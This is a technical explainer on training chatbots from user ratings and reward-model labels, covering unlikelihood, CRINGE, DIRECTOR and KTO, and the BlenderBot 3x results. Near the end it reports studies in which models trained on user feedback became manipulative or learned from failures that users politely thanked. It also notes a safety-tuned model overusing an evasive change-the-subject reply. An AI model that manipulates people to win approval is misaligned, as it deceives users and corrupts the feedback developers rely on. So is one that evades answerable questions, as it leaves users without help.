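The predicted label "bad" is less reliable than "good", and mistakes in it can also do more damage. If a developer uses a good reply as a negative target, the dialogue model learns to avoid something it should keep doing. Leaving the same reply out of the training data does very little harm, because hundreds of other good replies remain. Mistakes among the positive targets matter too, but only 3% of those targets are bad in the first row, compared with 17% if the whole log had been used for training.

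If penalising a good reply does $k$ times as much harm as penalising a bad reply does good, then a reply is worth using as a negative target only if its chance of being bad is above $k/(k+1)$. For $k=4$, that threshold is 80%. Nobody knows $k$ exactly, but a developer who thinks it is well above 1 should set the threshold above 50%.

### Leaving uncertain turns unlabelled

Developers have handled uncertain turns differently. In JUICER, Shi and colleagues used the classifier to label every turn that lacked a human label. Starting with the second round of training BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues accepted a good or bad label only if the reward model gave it a probability above 80%. PerSPL also leaves turns with mid-range scores unlabelled, using a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the dataset. Its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers varied the threshold on one dataset.

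When the log has millions of turns, developers can leave the uncertain ones unlabelled and still have plenty of data, but doing so changes the mix of training data. The reward model tends to be confident about replies that resemble its own training examples, and less confident about sarcasm, rare topics or languages that seldom appear in those examples. The dialogue model therefore gets the least new training where it may need it most. Developers can send some of the uncertain turns to human annotators, whose labels are more useful there than on turns the reward model already labels correctly.

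A high threshold also doesn't filter out the reward model's confident mistakes. If the model scores every cheerful reply at 0.95, cheerful replies that are wrong will pass any threshold below that.

### Soft labels

A developer can keep a probability as a soft label instead of rounding it to a hard one. A reply with a 0.7 chance of being good then counts as 0.7 of a good example and 0.3 of a bad one. Ten such replies add up to seven good examples and three bad ones, which is what human annotators would find on average if the probabilities were accurate. Hard labels would count all ten as good. Soft labels also avoid treating replies at 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites.

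Soft labels need accurate probabilities, while a hard label needs only a score on the correct side of the cut-off. Soft labels are also awkward for training the dialogue model. A reply labelled 0.5 would push the model's weights in both directions, adding noise and little useful signal, so leaving such replies unlabelled seems better. Soft labels are better suited to training another classifier, where the target can be any number from 0 to 1.

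### Overwriting the user's own rating

The reward model can also score turns that users have rated, and its score will sometimes differ from the user's rating. JUICER keeps the user's rating and predicts only the missing ones. Xu and colleagues point out that relabelling every turn might fix errors in the existing ratings but might also introduce new ones.

There is a good case for overwriting users' ratings if the aim is to match crowdworkers. BlenderBot 3's ratings had a balanced accuracy of about 74% against crowdworkers' verdicts, while the best reward models agreed with crowdworkers on almost 90% of turns, though on an easier test. But the user who wanted a vegan recipe had information that the reward model had no access to. Overwriting that thumbs-down would replace the user's actual opinion with a guess about what most people would think.

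Combining the user's rating with the reward model's score is better than choosing one. The odds that crowdworkers would call a reply bad were about five times as high after a thumbs-down. If that factor holds at every score, a thumbs-down lowers a reply scored at 70% likely to be good to about 32%, and one scored at 95% to about 79%. Any reply that scored below about 83% would be more likely bad than good after a thumbs-down. The developer should use cross-validated scores, because a reward model may reproduce the ratings it was trained on.

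Ju and colleagues tested a cruder blend called soft bootstrapping on SafetyMix, their benchmark with hostile raters. The classifier trains towards

$$\beta t+(1-\beta)p,$$

where $t$ is the user's label, $p$ is the classifier's own current prediction and $\beta$ sets how much the user counts. With standard trolls, who flip most labels, it reduced the error rate from 31% to 24%, about as much as flipping the suspicious labels outright (23%). With gaslight trolls, who mark only unsafe text and call all of it safe, flipping raised the error rate from 21% to 29%, while blending left it at 21%. But blending was worse than ordinary training with careless raters, at 19% compared with 16%. Overall it looks like a safer choice than overwriting, though a weaker one than removing bad raters.

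### Random and systematic errors

Two reward models with the same 88% accuracy can produce very different chatbots if one makes mistakes at random and the other makes them all on a few kinds of reply.

Random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a label is flipped. Good replies get the label "good" with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and bad ones with probability $\varepsilon$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

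$$(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon=1-2\varepsilon.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.12$ the gap is $1-2\varepsilon=0.76$. The data needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared, so the developer needs about 1.7 times as many examples as with perfect labels. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the developer needs 25 times as many, and at $\varepsilon=0.5$ no amount is enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects for random flips by dividing by the same $1-2\varepsilon$, and suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most human annotation.

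Experiments fit this picture. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports training a reward model after replacing half of its labels with random ones. Its RewardBench score fell from 84% to 76%, and fell to about chance only when all the labels were random. In *PaTaRM* (2025), an ordinary preference model declined steadily as the researchers flipped more labels, and reached chance when they flipped half. (Flipping a label is harsher than replacing it with a random one, which is sometimes right.)

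More data doesn't fix systematic errors, because the wrong labels agree with each other. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, express this by letting the error rate $\rho(x)$ depend on the example $x$, here a prompt with its reply. The expected training loss is then

$$(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{clean}}(x)+\rho(x)\,L_{\text{wrong}}(x).$$

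Where $\rho(x)$ is above one half, wrong labels outweigh correct ones, even if the average error rate is low. They warn that a reward model will memorise these errors and that later optimisation of the chatbot will amplify them. Their remedy is to exclude labels that clash with those on similar replies. This should work well for scattered mistakes, but if a model has mislabelled a whole category, the wrong labels agree with each other and are not excluded, as with gaslight trolls.

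In the worked example, the model marks 20 bad replies per 1,000 as good. If all of them repeat the same phrase several times, they consistently train the dialogue model to treat repetition as acceptable. At that rate, BlenderBot 3's log would supply more than 50,000 such replies. Xu and colleagues noticed a similar problem after the first round of training. Their reward model was missing repeated phrases, repeated characters and bad punctuation, so they added simple rules to catch them.

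People have to read replies to find errors like these, preferably sorted by topic, length and language as well as by score. A sample of 100 replies marked bad is enough to estimate what share really are bad to within about 10 percentage points. Spread over twenty topics, the same sample would reveal only the worst failures in any one topic.

### Confirmation bias

Besides training the dialogue model on the predicted labels, a developer can train the reward model on them, a procedure called self-training. The hope is that the reward model becomes more accurate without the developer paying for more labels.

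Labelling unrated turns with the reward model's own predictions risks confirmation bias, which Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* as overfitting to the network's own incorrect predictions. The derivative of the reward model's loss is $q-s$, where $q$ is the model's score and $s$ is the label. A reply scored 0.6 gets the hard label 1, so the derivative is −0.4 and training raises the score whether or not the reply is good. In the next round, the score is closer to the label even though the model has received no new information about the reply. If the model's current score is used as a soft label instead, $q-s$ is zero and the reply has no effect on training.

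Arazo and colleagues tested naive self-training, in which a model trains on labels it predicted itself, on image classifiers. With only 500 human labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 52%. Training on the 500 labels alone gave about 44% under slightly different conditions, so the predicted labels probably made the classifier worse. With 4,000 human labels, self-training helped, and the error rate was 11% compared with 19% without it. For self-training to help, the starting model has to be good enough that its correct labels outweigh its mistakes.

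Two changes greatly reduced the error rate with 500 labels. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels and makes it less overconfident, reduced the error rate to 32%. Also including at least 16 human-labelled images in every training batch of 100, which would otherwise have had about one, reduced it to 14%. This second change is easy to copy with ratings, since it only requires repeating the human-labelled turns more often.

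Self-training has also worked for reward models. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, trained Llama 3 8B on one-sixteenth of a large set of human and AI preference labels, then had it label the remaining pairs. They kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, retrained, and repeated the cycle. The RewardBench score rose from 68.8% to 84.2% in three rounds, close to the 86.2% reached by training on all the original labels.

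Another of their models, PairRM, started self-training without any new labels from the dataset. Its average rose from 58% to 70%, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 53% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. He et al. attribute a similar weakness in a different model to a conflict between test categories that favour long replies and ones that favour simple replies. PairRM may have started with a mild preference for long replies that self-training strengthened.

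PerSPL also starts each round from a freshly initialised model, so that the old model's mistakes can't carry over through its weights, only through the labels it assigned.

### How a reward model ages

After each redeployment, the log contains replies from a version of the chatbot that the reward model has never scored, and users may also start asking for different things.

Nie and colleagues saw accuracy drop between September's and October's comparisons, and again in the next two batches, from November and December 2024. On logged conversations, preference models picked the better reply in about 56% to 62% of comparisons from batches later than their training data. Once a batch was added to the training data, accuracy on it was 72% to 74%. On annotators' own chats with the characters, accuracy was 50% to 55% before a batch was added and 63% to 67% after.

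The September model's performance dropped as soon as it was tested on October's batch, and it did no worse on December's. Part of the drop may therefore come from what training and test data share within any batch, such as annotators or similar prompts, rather than from changes in the chatbot. The December model, trained on all four batches, did slightly better on September's comparisons than the September model had, so developers can keep their old labels and add new ones.

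PerSPL tested the effect of changing the chatbot more directly, using simulated users and deliberately noisy labels. Adding predicted labels raised accuracy by 3.2 points when the unlabelled replies came from the same language models as the labelled ones. The gain fell to 2.1 points when half of the unlabelled replies came from models not represented in the labelled data, and to 0.7 points when all of them did.

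A reward model's labels can get worse as the chatbot improves, even if the reward model stays equally accurate. Suppose the chatbot in the worked example improves until 950 of its 1,000 replies are good. At 88% accuracy on each class, the reward model now marks 158 replies as bad, but only 28% of those are actually bad. The developer therefore has to choose a new threshold for each version, using human labels on a fresh sample of its replies.

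## Training on turns labelled good and bad

After labelling, the developer has a log of replies marked good or bad. The chatbot can be fine-tuned on the good replies with the ordinary loss. Training on the bad ones requires a different loss, and a poorly chosen loss can make the chatbot worse overall.

### Fine-tuning on the good turns

The simplest method keeps every turn labelled good, deletes the rest and fine-tunes as usual. The chatbot could already write all of these replies, but filtering raises the share of good ones in the training data. In the earlier worked example, a model that perfectly imitated the turns labelled good would write good replies about 97% of the time, up from 83%. Real training falls short of this, partly because the log contains no good replies to imitate in contexts where the chatbot always fails. Filtering removes those contexts, which tilts the training set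 towards questions that the chatbot already handles well.

A model can also improve just from training on more conversations, whatever their quality. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) controlled for this by training one model on replies that users had reacted well to and another on the same number of random chats. The model trained on random chats won 64% to 75% of its comparisons, depending on the automatic judge. The model trained on well-received replies did better still.

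### What the bad turns add

A reply labelled bad can be more informative than one labelled good, because it is a mistake that this chatbot actually makes, while a good reply is one of many that would have suited the context.

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions, mainly with Mistral 7B. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct answers and another on wrong answers, then picked the answer $y$ with the highest

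$$\log p_{\text{right}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{wrong}}(y\mid x).$$

During one phase of training, wrong answers improved accuracy much more than right ones did. Accuracy jumped instead of climbing gradually, and the pair of models clearly beat a model trained only on correct answers. However, choosing among four fixed answers is much easier than writing a reply. The method also never lowers any probability in a model that has to write, because the second copy learns to produce wrong answers and the subtraction happens afterwards.

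### Why lowering a probability can damage the model

A developer could train a single model against a bad reply by reversing the sign of the usual loss and minimising $\log p$ for each token in the reply, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. Unlikelihood training, a milder alternative, minimises $-\log(1-p)$. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) points out that both losses lower the probability of these tokens without specifying where that probability should go.

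It has to go somewhere, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. The model gives each token $k$ a score $s_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Let $b$ be the bad token. The derivative of $\log p_b$ is $1-p_b$ with respect to the score of $b$ and $-p_k$ with respect to the score of any other token $k$. A training step with the reversed loss therefore lowers the bad token's score and raises the score of every other token $k$ in proportion to its current probability $p_k$.

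For example, suppose the model in the tomato conversation is choosing the next word after "Water them when the", and training takes one step of size 1 directly on the scores.

| Next word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| soil | 60% | +0.60 | 70.8% |
| top | 25% | +0.25 | 20.8% |
| pot | 10% | +0.10 | 7.2% |
| pizza (bad) | 5% | −0.95 | 1.3% |

"Pizza" lost less than 4 points, but "soil" gained almost 11. The rest of that gain came from "top" and "pot", which were good words. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Over many steps, it makes a chatbot's replies more repetitive. The reversed loss also has no lower limit. Once "pizza" has almost no probability left, training pushes its score down slightly harder than before, although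 lowering it further has no benefit.

Unlikelihood training avoids that last problem because its push on the bad token's score is just $p_b$. For "pizza" at 5%, the push is 0.05 instead of 0.95. But it pushes hardest on tokens the model is confident in, which *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) notes are probably prepositions, punctuation and parts of fixed phrases. Suppose the bad reply asks "What are your favourite toppings?" and the model gave "are" a probability of 90%. Unlikelihood training then pushes "are" down 18 times as hard as "pizza" at 5%, although the grammar was fine. This can make the model's writing less fluent.

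Both problems come partly from penalising every token in the reply. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that such penalties aren't always harmful, but that reducing the penalty on selected tokens worked better than penalising a whole wrong answer.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured squeezing in DPO, which widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and worse reply in each pair. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on Anthropic's preference pairs. The gap grew by 14.5, so training seemed to be going well. But the log-probability of the better replies fell by 11.9, making a typical one about 150,000 times less likely. Log-probability also fell by 26.4 for the worse replies and 27.6 for unrelated replies, while it rose by 5.9 for the model's own top choices.

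Their remedy is to weaken the penalty on replies that are already unlikely. Let $s$ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the worse reply. The penalty is multiplied by

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big),$$

which is 0.99 at $s=0.2$ and 0.02 at $s=0.02$. With this change, the better replies gained 1.2 and unrelated replies lost only 1.4, though the gap grew by just 8.5. Squeezing also decreased in the other models they tried, which had up to 7 billion parameters.

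### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, deal with the missing destination by choosing one. For each token of a bad reply, they pick an alternative token and train the model to prefer it. The log doesn't contain the right alternative, so they take it from the model's own top choices:

1. Run the dialogue model on the context and the bad reply so far, which gives a score for every possible next token.
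2. Take the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, leaving out the bad one.
3. Sample one of them, with probabilities given by a softmax over those $k$ scores.
4. Treat the sampled token and the bad token as the only two options, and apply cross-entropy with the sampled one as the right answer.

If $s^+$ is the alternative's score and $s^-$ the bad token's, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}=\log\big(1+e^{\,s^--s^+}\big).$$

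Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s^+}$ gives the second form. Its derivative is $\sigma(s^--s^+)$ with respect to the bad token's score and $-\sigma(s^--s^+)$ with respect to the alternative's. Each step therefore moves the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions and doesn't directly change any other score.

Suppose the bad token scores 5 and the model's three best alternatives score 3, 2 and 1. A softmax over the three alternatives gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% of being picked. The table compares the result when the alternative scoring 3 is picked with a case where the bad token already scores well below the picked alternative.

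| Bad token's score | Alternative's score | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the first case, one step of size 1 moves the scores to 4.12 and 3.88, which almost closes the gap. In the second, the loss barely affects the bad token. The penalty therefore fades once it is no longer needed, as Mouiche and Bahi intended when they designed the gate.

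CRINGE can push down a harmless word in a bad reply, such as "are", almost as hard as it can if the word scores far above its alternatives. Training on good replies has to push the word back up, and the weight $\alpha$ in the full loss, $L_{\text{good}}+\alpha L_{\text{CRINGE}}$, balances the two. As Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge, the method also assumes that the model's other top choices are reasonable. If a chatbot has learned nothing about seedlings, the alternative to "pizza" may be equally irrelevant, such as "pasta".

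### DIRECTOR's second output

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) keeps the bad labels out of the next-word loss. Its model has two output layers, or heads, on one shared network. The language modelling head gives each token its usual probability. The classifier head gives each token a separate estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the text is good if that token comes next.

Bayes' rule explains how to combine them. The probability of a token, given that the text should be good, is proportional to

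$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\times P(\text{good}\mid x_{<t},x_t).$$

The first factor comes from the language modelling head and the second from the classifier head. DIRECTOR adds an exponent $\gamma$ to control how much the classifier counts:

$$P(x_t)=\frac1Z\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(\text{good})^{\gamma},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an invented case with three possible next words, the combination works out as follows.

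| Next word | Language modelling head | Classifier head | Combined, $\gamma=1$ | Combined, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| dry | 30% | 0.9 | 56% | 65% |
| soil | 20% | 0.8 | 33% | 34% |

The classifier has no effect at $\gamma=0$. Developers can change $\gamma$ after training, but undoing a penalty that has altered the weights requires retraining.

Training alternates between ordinary text, which trains the language modelling head, and labelled replies, which train the classifier head. Every token in a bad reply gets the label "bad" unless someone has labelled each token separately. At each position, only the token that appeared has a label, so the classifier's outputs for the rest of the vocabulary get no training. Arora and colleagues improved the results by pulling those outputs towards 0.5. Both losses also train the shared network. With the original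 language model frozen, 77.5% of replies to toxic messages were safe, compared with 90.3% when the whole network could change.

DIRECTOR can steer a reply from its first word, whereas a reranker helps only if one of the finished drafts is good. It is also fast, taking 0.32 seconds per reply compared with 0.23 for the original model. FUDGE, an older method that runs a separate classifier on the ten most likely tokens at every step, took 2 seconds. DIRECTOR's main drawback is that its second head changes the model's architecture, so it is harder to add to an existing system than a new loss.

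### How the methods compared

Adolphs and colleagues tested these methods on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot with two kinds of labelled data, one for toxic replies and one for replies that contradict something the chatbot said earlier. They used trained classifiers to evaluate the results.

| Method | Safe replies to toxic messages | Replies without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 79.3% |
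| Reranking | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

None of this made ordinary conversation noticeably worse. The researchers measured this with F1 overlap, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in a human reply with the share of the human's words that appear in the model's reply. Even good chatbots get low scores because there are many ways to answer. In the safety experiment, the original model scored 15.9 and repeated CRINGE scored 16.6.

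In the repeated version, the model writes new replies after training, a classifier labels them, and training continues with the new examples added. The safety classifier that labelled those replies also judged the final ones, so the 99.9% figure is probably too high, though a check with a different safety tool gave a result in the same direction. In the DIRECTOR experiments, people judged 150 replies from each model and found 107 of DIRECTOR's safe, compared with 54 of the original model's.

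FITS, a set of crowdworker conversations collected for *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, is closer to thumbs ratings than toxicity or contradiction labels are, because its labels cover anything people disliked. Training a 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2 on FITS raised F1 overlap from 14.9 to 17.8 with CRINGE, and to 17.5 with either unlikelihood or the best version of DIRECTOR. CRINGE therefore has only a small advantage over plain unlikelihood on general feedback.

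### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses good and bad labels in a single loss. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO needs no reward model during training. It keeps a frozen copy of the dialogue model from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measures how much more likely the current model $\pi_\theta$ has become to write a given reply:

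$$r=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This number takes the place of a reward. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of the same quantity over replies the current model would write, which measures how far it has drifted from the frozen copy. The loss for one reply is

$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big]\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]\ \text{if bad}.$$

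The loss falls as $r$ rises above $z_0$ for good replies and as it drops below $z_0$ for bad ones. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each label counts, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect levels off.

The reference point $z_0$ discourages the model from making good replies more probable through changes that affect everything it writes, because those changes also raise $z_0$, which cancels the gain. Generating new replies to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each context in a small batch with the reply to a different context, averaging $r$ over those mismatched pairs, and replacing any negative average with zero.

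KTO also limits the damage from negative targets. The push on $r$ is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is largest when $r=z_0$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, a bad reply whose log-probability has already fallen by 50 gets less than 3% of the maximum push. So does a reply labelled good if the rest of the training has lowered its log-probability by 50. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such replies are often mislabelled, so ignoring them helps with noisy feedback. But KTO may also ignore replies that are correct but hard to learn, and it gives little protection against a reward model's systematic mistakes.

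When one label is much more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le 1.5,$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad replies. The cautious cut-offs in the earlier worked example gave 767 good labels and 85 bad ones, so with $\lambda_D=1$, $\lambda_U$ should be between 6 and 9. But about six of those 85 replies were actually good, and each of those mistakes would then count six to nine times. A developer who doesn't trust the bad labels should probably use a lower weight than the rule suggests.

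Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO by splitting preference pairs into separate good and bad replies. On a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 39.0% before either method, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one reply from each pair, which is closer to having ratings. With both replies, removing $z_0$ lowered KTO's accuracy to 49.5%. In another experiment, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good replies. But all of this data came from preference pairs, so it lacked the uneven topics and moods of real ratings.

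### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

A range of recent systems use KTO. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) used it to train web-search agents with 9 and 27 billion parameters, after ordinary fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. The researchers labelled whole searches instead of single replies. A good search had to end in an answer that the evidence supported, while a bad one might jump to a conclusion or continue long after finding the answer. KTO gave better results than DPO on data from the same pool, but the two methods used differently arranged examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function.

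*MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) uses it to add emotional support to medical answers. *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses it for a software operations tool because staff can more easily label one output good or bad than rank several. For developers with thumbs ratings, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the data format that TRL, a free training library, accepts: a prompt, a reply, and a true-or-false label.

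Some developers still fine-tune on good replies alone, usually newly generated ones. Nie and colleagues do this through rejection sampling for Meta's character chatbots. Meta deploys only 70-billion-parameter versions of these chatbots, but Nie and colleagues also draw candidate replies from 405-billion-parameter versions, so a training target can be better than anything the deployed chatbot would write.

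### The BlenderBot 3x experiment

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of predicted labels as training targets. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on its deployment log in several ways, using ordinary fine-tuning for good replies and CRINGE for bad ones. They compared the results automatically, using the share of new replies that the reward model classified as good and the F1 overlap with replies written by members of the research lab. The first measure favours models trained on that reward model's labels.

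| Training data added | Marked good by the reward model | F1 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All the users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the chatbot's logged turns | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Raw user ratings | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Good and bad labels from a reward model trained only on ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Good labels only, from the full reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
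| Good and bad labels from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

(The full reward model had also trained on crowdworker labels and safety data. Every row below the second includes the public datasets.)

Training directly on the ratings gave the lowest F1 overlap in the table, 15.22. This is less surprising given that crowdworkers thought about half of the disliked replies were good, so roughly half of the negative targets were probably wrong. Training a reward model on the same ratings, then training the dialogue model on its labels, raised the overlap to 16.78 without any new human judgements. The reward model averaged out some of the noise and extended the labels to millions of other turns, though the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Adding crowdworker labels and safety data to the reward model's training data raised the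 overlap by another 0.7.

Adding bad labels to the good ones raised F1 overlap by 0.84 but raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the bad labels were useless. Keeping only the good turns, by contrast, raised the reward model's score by 6 points over using every logged turn but left F1 overlap almost unchanged.

All these differences in F1 overlap are small, and Xu and colleagues report no margins of error. They also couldn't tune every version fully, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. The improvement from 16.52 to 17.48 is more convincing because it fits the pattern of the other rows.

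For the second round, the researchers had the improved model write new replies, labelled them with the reward model and added them to the training data. The paper's table gives a reward score of 94.5% for this round, but its text gives 90.4%, which is also the first round's score and may have been repeated by mistake. The F1 overlap is 17.76 in both places.

### The safety cost

Training on the good and bad labels didn't make the chatbot safer, although the reward model had learned from safety data. In the most adversarial contexts, where users had sent or provoked a lot of offensive text, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. All the safety percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 test replies at each adversarial level. If so, the drop could be due to chance, but a meaningful improvement is unlikely. Xu and colleagues suspect that safety was only a small part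 of what the reward model measured, and that some of the replies labelled good were unsafe.

They then tried adding examples aimed at safety.

| Model | Safe replies, most adversarial contexts | Marked good by the reward model | F1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.2% | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Good and bad labels | 59.8% | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| + unsafe replies as negative targets | 64.8% | 71.3% | 12.27 |
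| + one fixed safe reply | 99.4% | 39.7% | 13.82 |
| + varied safe replies | 99.4% | 87.7% | 15.59 |
| + varied safe replies, penalised in safe contexts | 99.6% | 90.4% | 17.18 |
| + the same, and unsafe replies as negative targets | 99.8% | 88.8% | 17.35 |

Negative targets alone did badly. The chatbot often became incoherent, probably because it had learned what to avoid in sensitive conversations without having enough examples of what to write instead. Giving it one fixed reply, a polite suggestion to change the subject, made it safe but led it to use that reply far too often. Varying the wording and mentioning something from the user's last message helped. Xu and colleagues then added the same evasions as negative targets in harmless conversations, which taught the model when not to use them. (A classifier judged safety here, and changing the subject nearly always counts as safe, so these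 figures don't show whether the replies were helpful.)

### What repeated rounds do

Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the full 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot's replies to be good before training, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after one, two and three rounds. Xu and colleagues also tightened their labelling in the second round, so the extra rounds may not have been the only cause of the improvement.

Other results are less encouraging. On FITS, the repeated version of CRINGE raised F1 overlap on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0 but lowered it on new topics from 18.4 to 17.8. Adolphs and colleagues think this may be due to overfitting. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) retrained a model over several rounds of live use, in a task where people told it which items to select. Fine-tuning only on positive turns worked best. One version using KTO got worse in the second and third rounds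 and started producing invalid commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers suspect that their KTO recipe works poorly when the same model is fine-tuned repeatedly, though better settings might help.

More rounds of training also give a model more chances to exploit flaws in the feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a model with repeated rounds of KTO on simulated thumbs ratings, and the model's replies became manipulative. According to the paper, the imperfect feedback caused this, and other training methods would probably have the same problem.

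*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the longest test, with 127 simulations of small Qwen3 models working for up to a year. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted in words. A judge decided which attempts were good, and at night the model trained on those, along with recent examples from earlier nights. Some versions also retried failed tasks and trained on the failure and the successful retry as a pair. The updated model then did the next day's tasks.

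Most of the experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop with test scores from 0 to 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week, and one year-long run finished at 61. When the model judged its own work and could see the user's reaction, the score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Changing how the nightly updates were stored in the model's weights didn't prevent the decline.

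Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction and stayed fixed during each run. One version mistook failures for successes when the user was polite. In one case, the model bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. In three of five runs, the model trained on between one and three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. Early mistakes do so much harm because the first night's training set is tiny.

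A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite failure. But those four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. Clear approval was rare, so they had only about two new examples a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of examples caused the decline, since runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day would be a good way to test this.

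These results may not carry over to a large chatbot. The WebShop model had only 0.6 billion parameters and mostly learned to finish a purchase instead of running out of time. Each night's training used only the 150 most recent examples, whereas BlenderBot 3x's training continued to include its older datasets.

A second set of experiments simulated customer service, which is closer to what a chatbot does. The customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order, and many sincerely thanked it after it had failed. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%.

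Even with the true outcome as judge, that model's success rate fell to 13%. All its training examples were correct, but almost three-quarters came from airline bookings, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on phone support, which its training examples didn't cover, fell from 32% to 10%. Kongsilp suggests balancing the training examples across skills but hasn't tested whether this prevents the decline.

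## Replacing a bad reply with a better one

CRINGE and similar losses can teach a chatbot not to answer a question about seedlings with remarks about pizza, but they don't teach it how often to water seedlings. To learn that, it needs a good reply in the same context, and the log contains only the bad one. A developer can have a model draft new replies to the user's message and keep the best. If the user explained what was wrong, a model can instead use the explanation to correct the bad reply.

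### Rejection sampling

Nie and colleagues build training targets for Meta's character chatbots with this loop:

1. Take a conversation from recent traffic, up to the user's latest message. Call it $x$.
2. Choose the most suitable model for $x$ from a pool of candidates.
3. Have that model write $k$ replies, $y_1,\dots,y_k$.
4. Score each reply with the reward model $r$, and find the highest score, $r_{\max}=\max_j r(x,y_j)$.
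5. If $r_{\max}\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is a minimum score set in advance, add $x$ and the top-scoring reply to the training set. Otherwise, drop $x$.

The chatbot then trains on these pairs with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Nie and colleagues rebuild the set from new conversations for each version, so the targets stay close to what the current chatbot writes.

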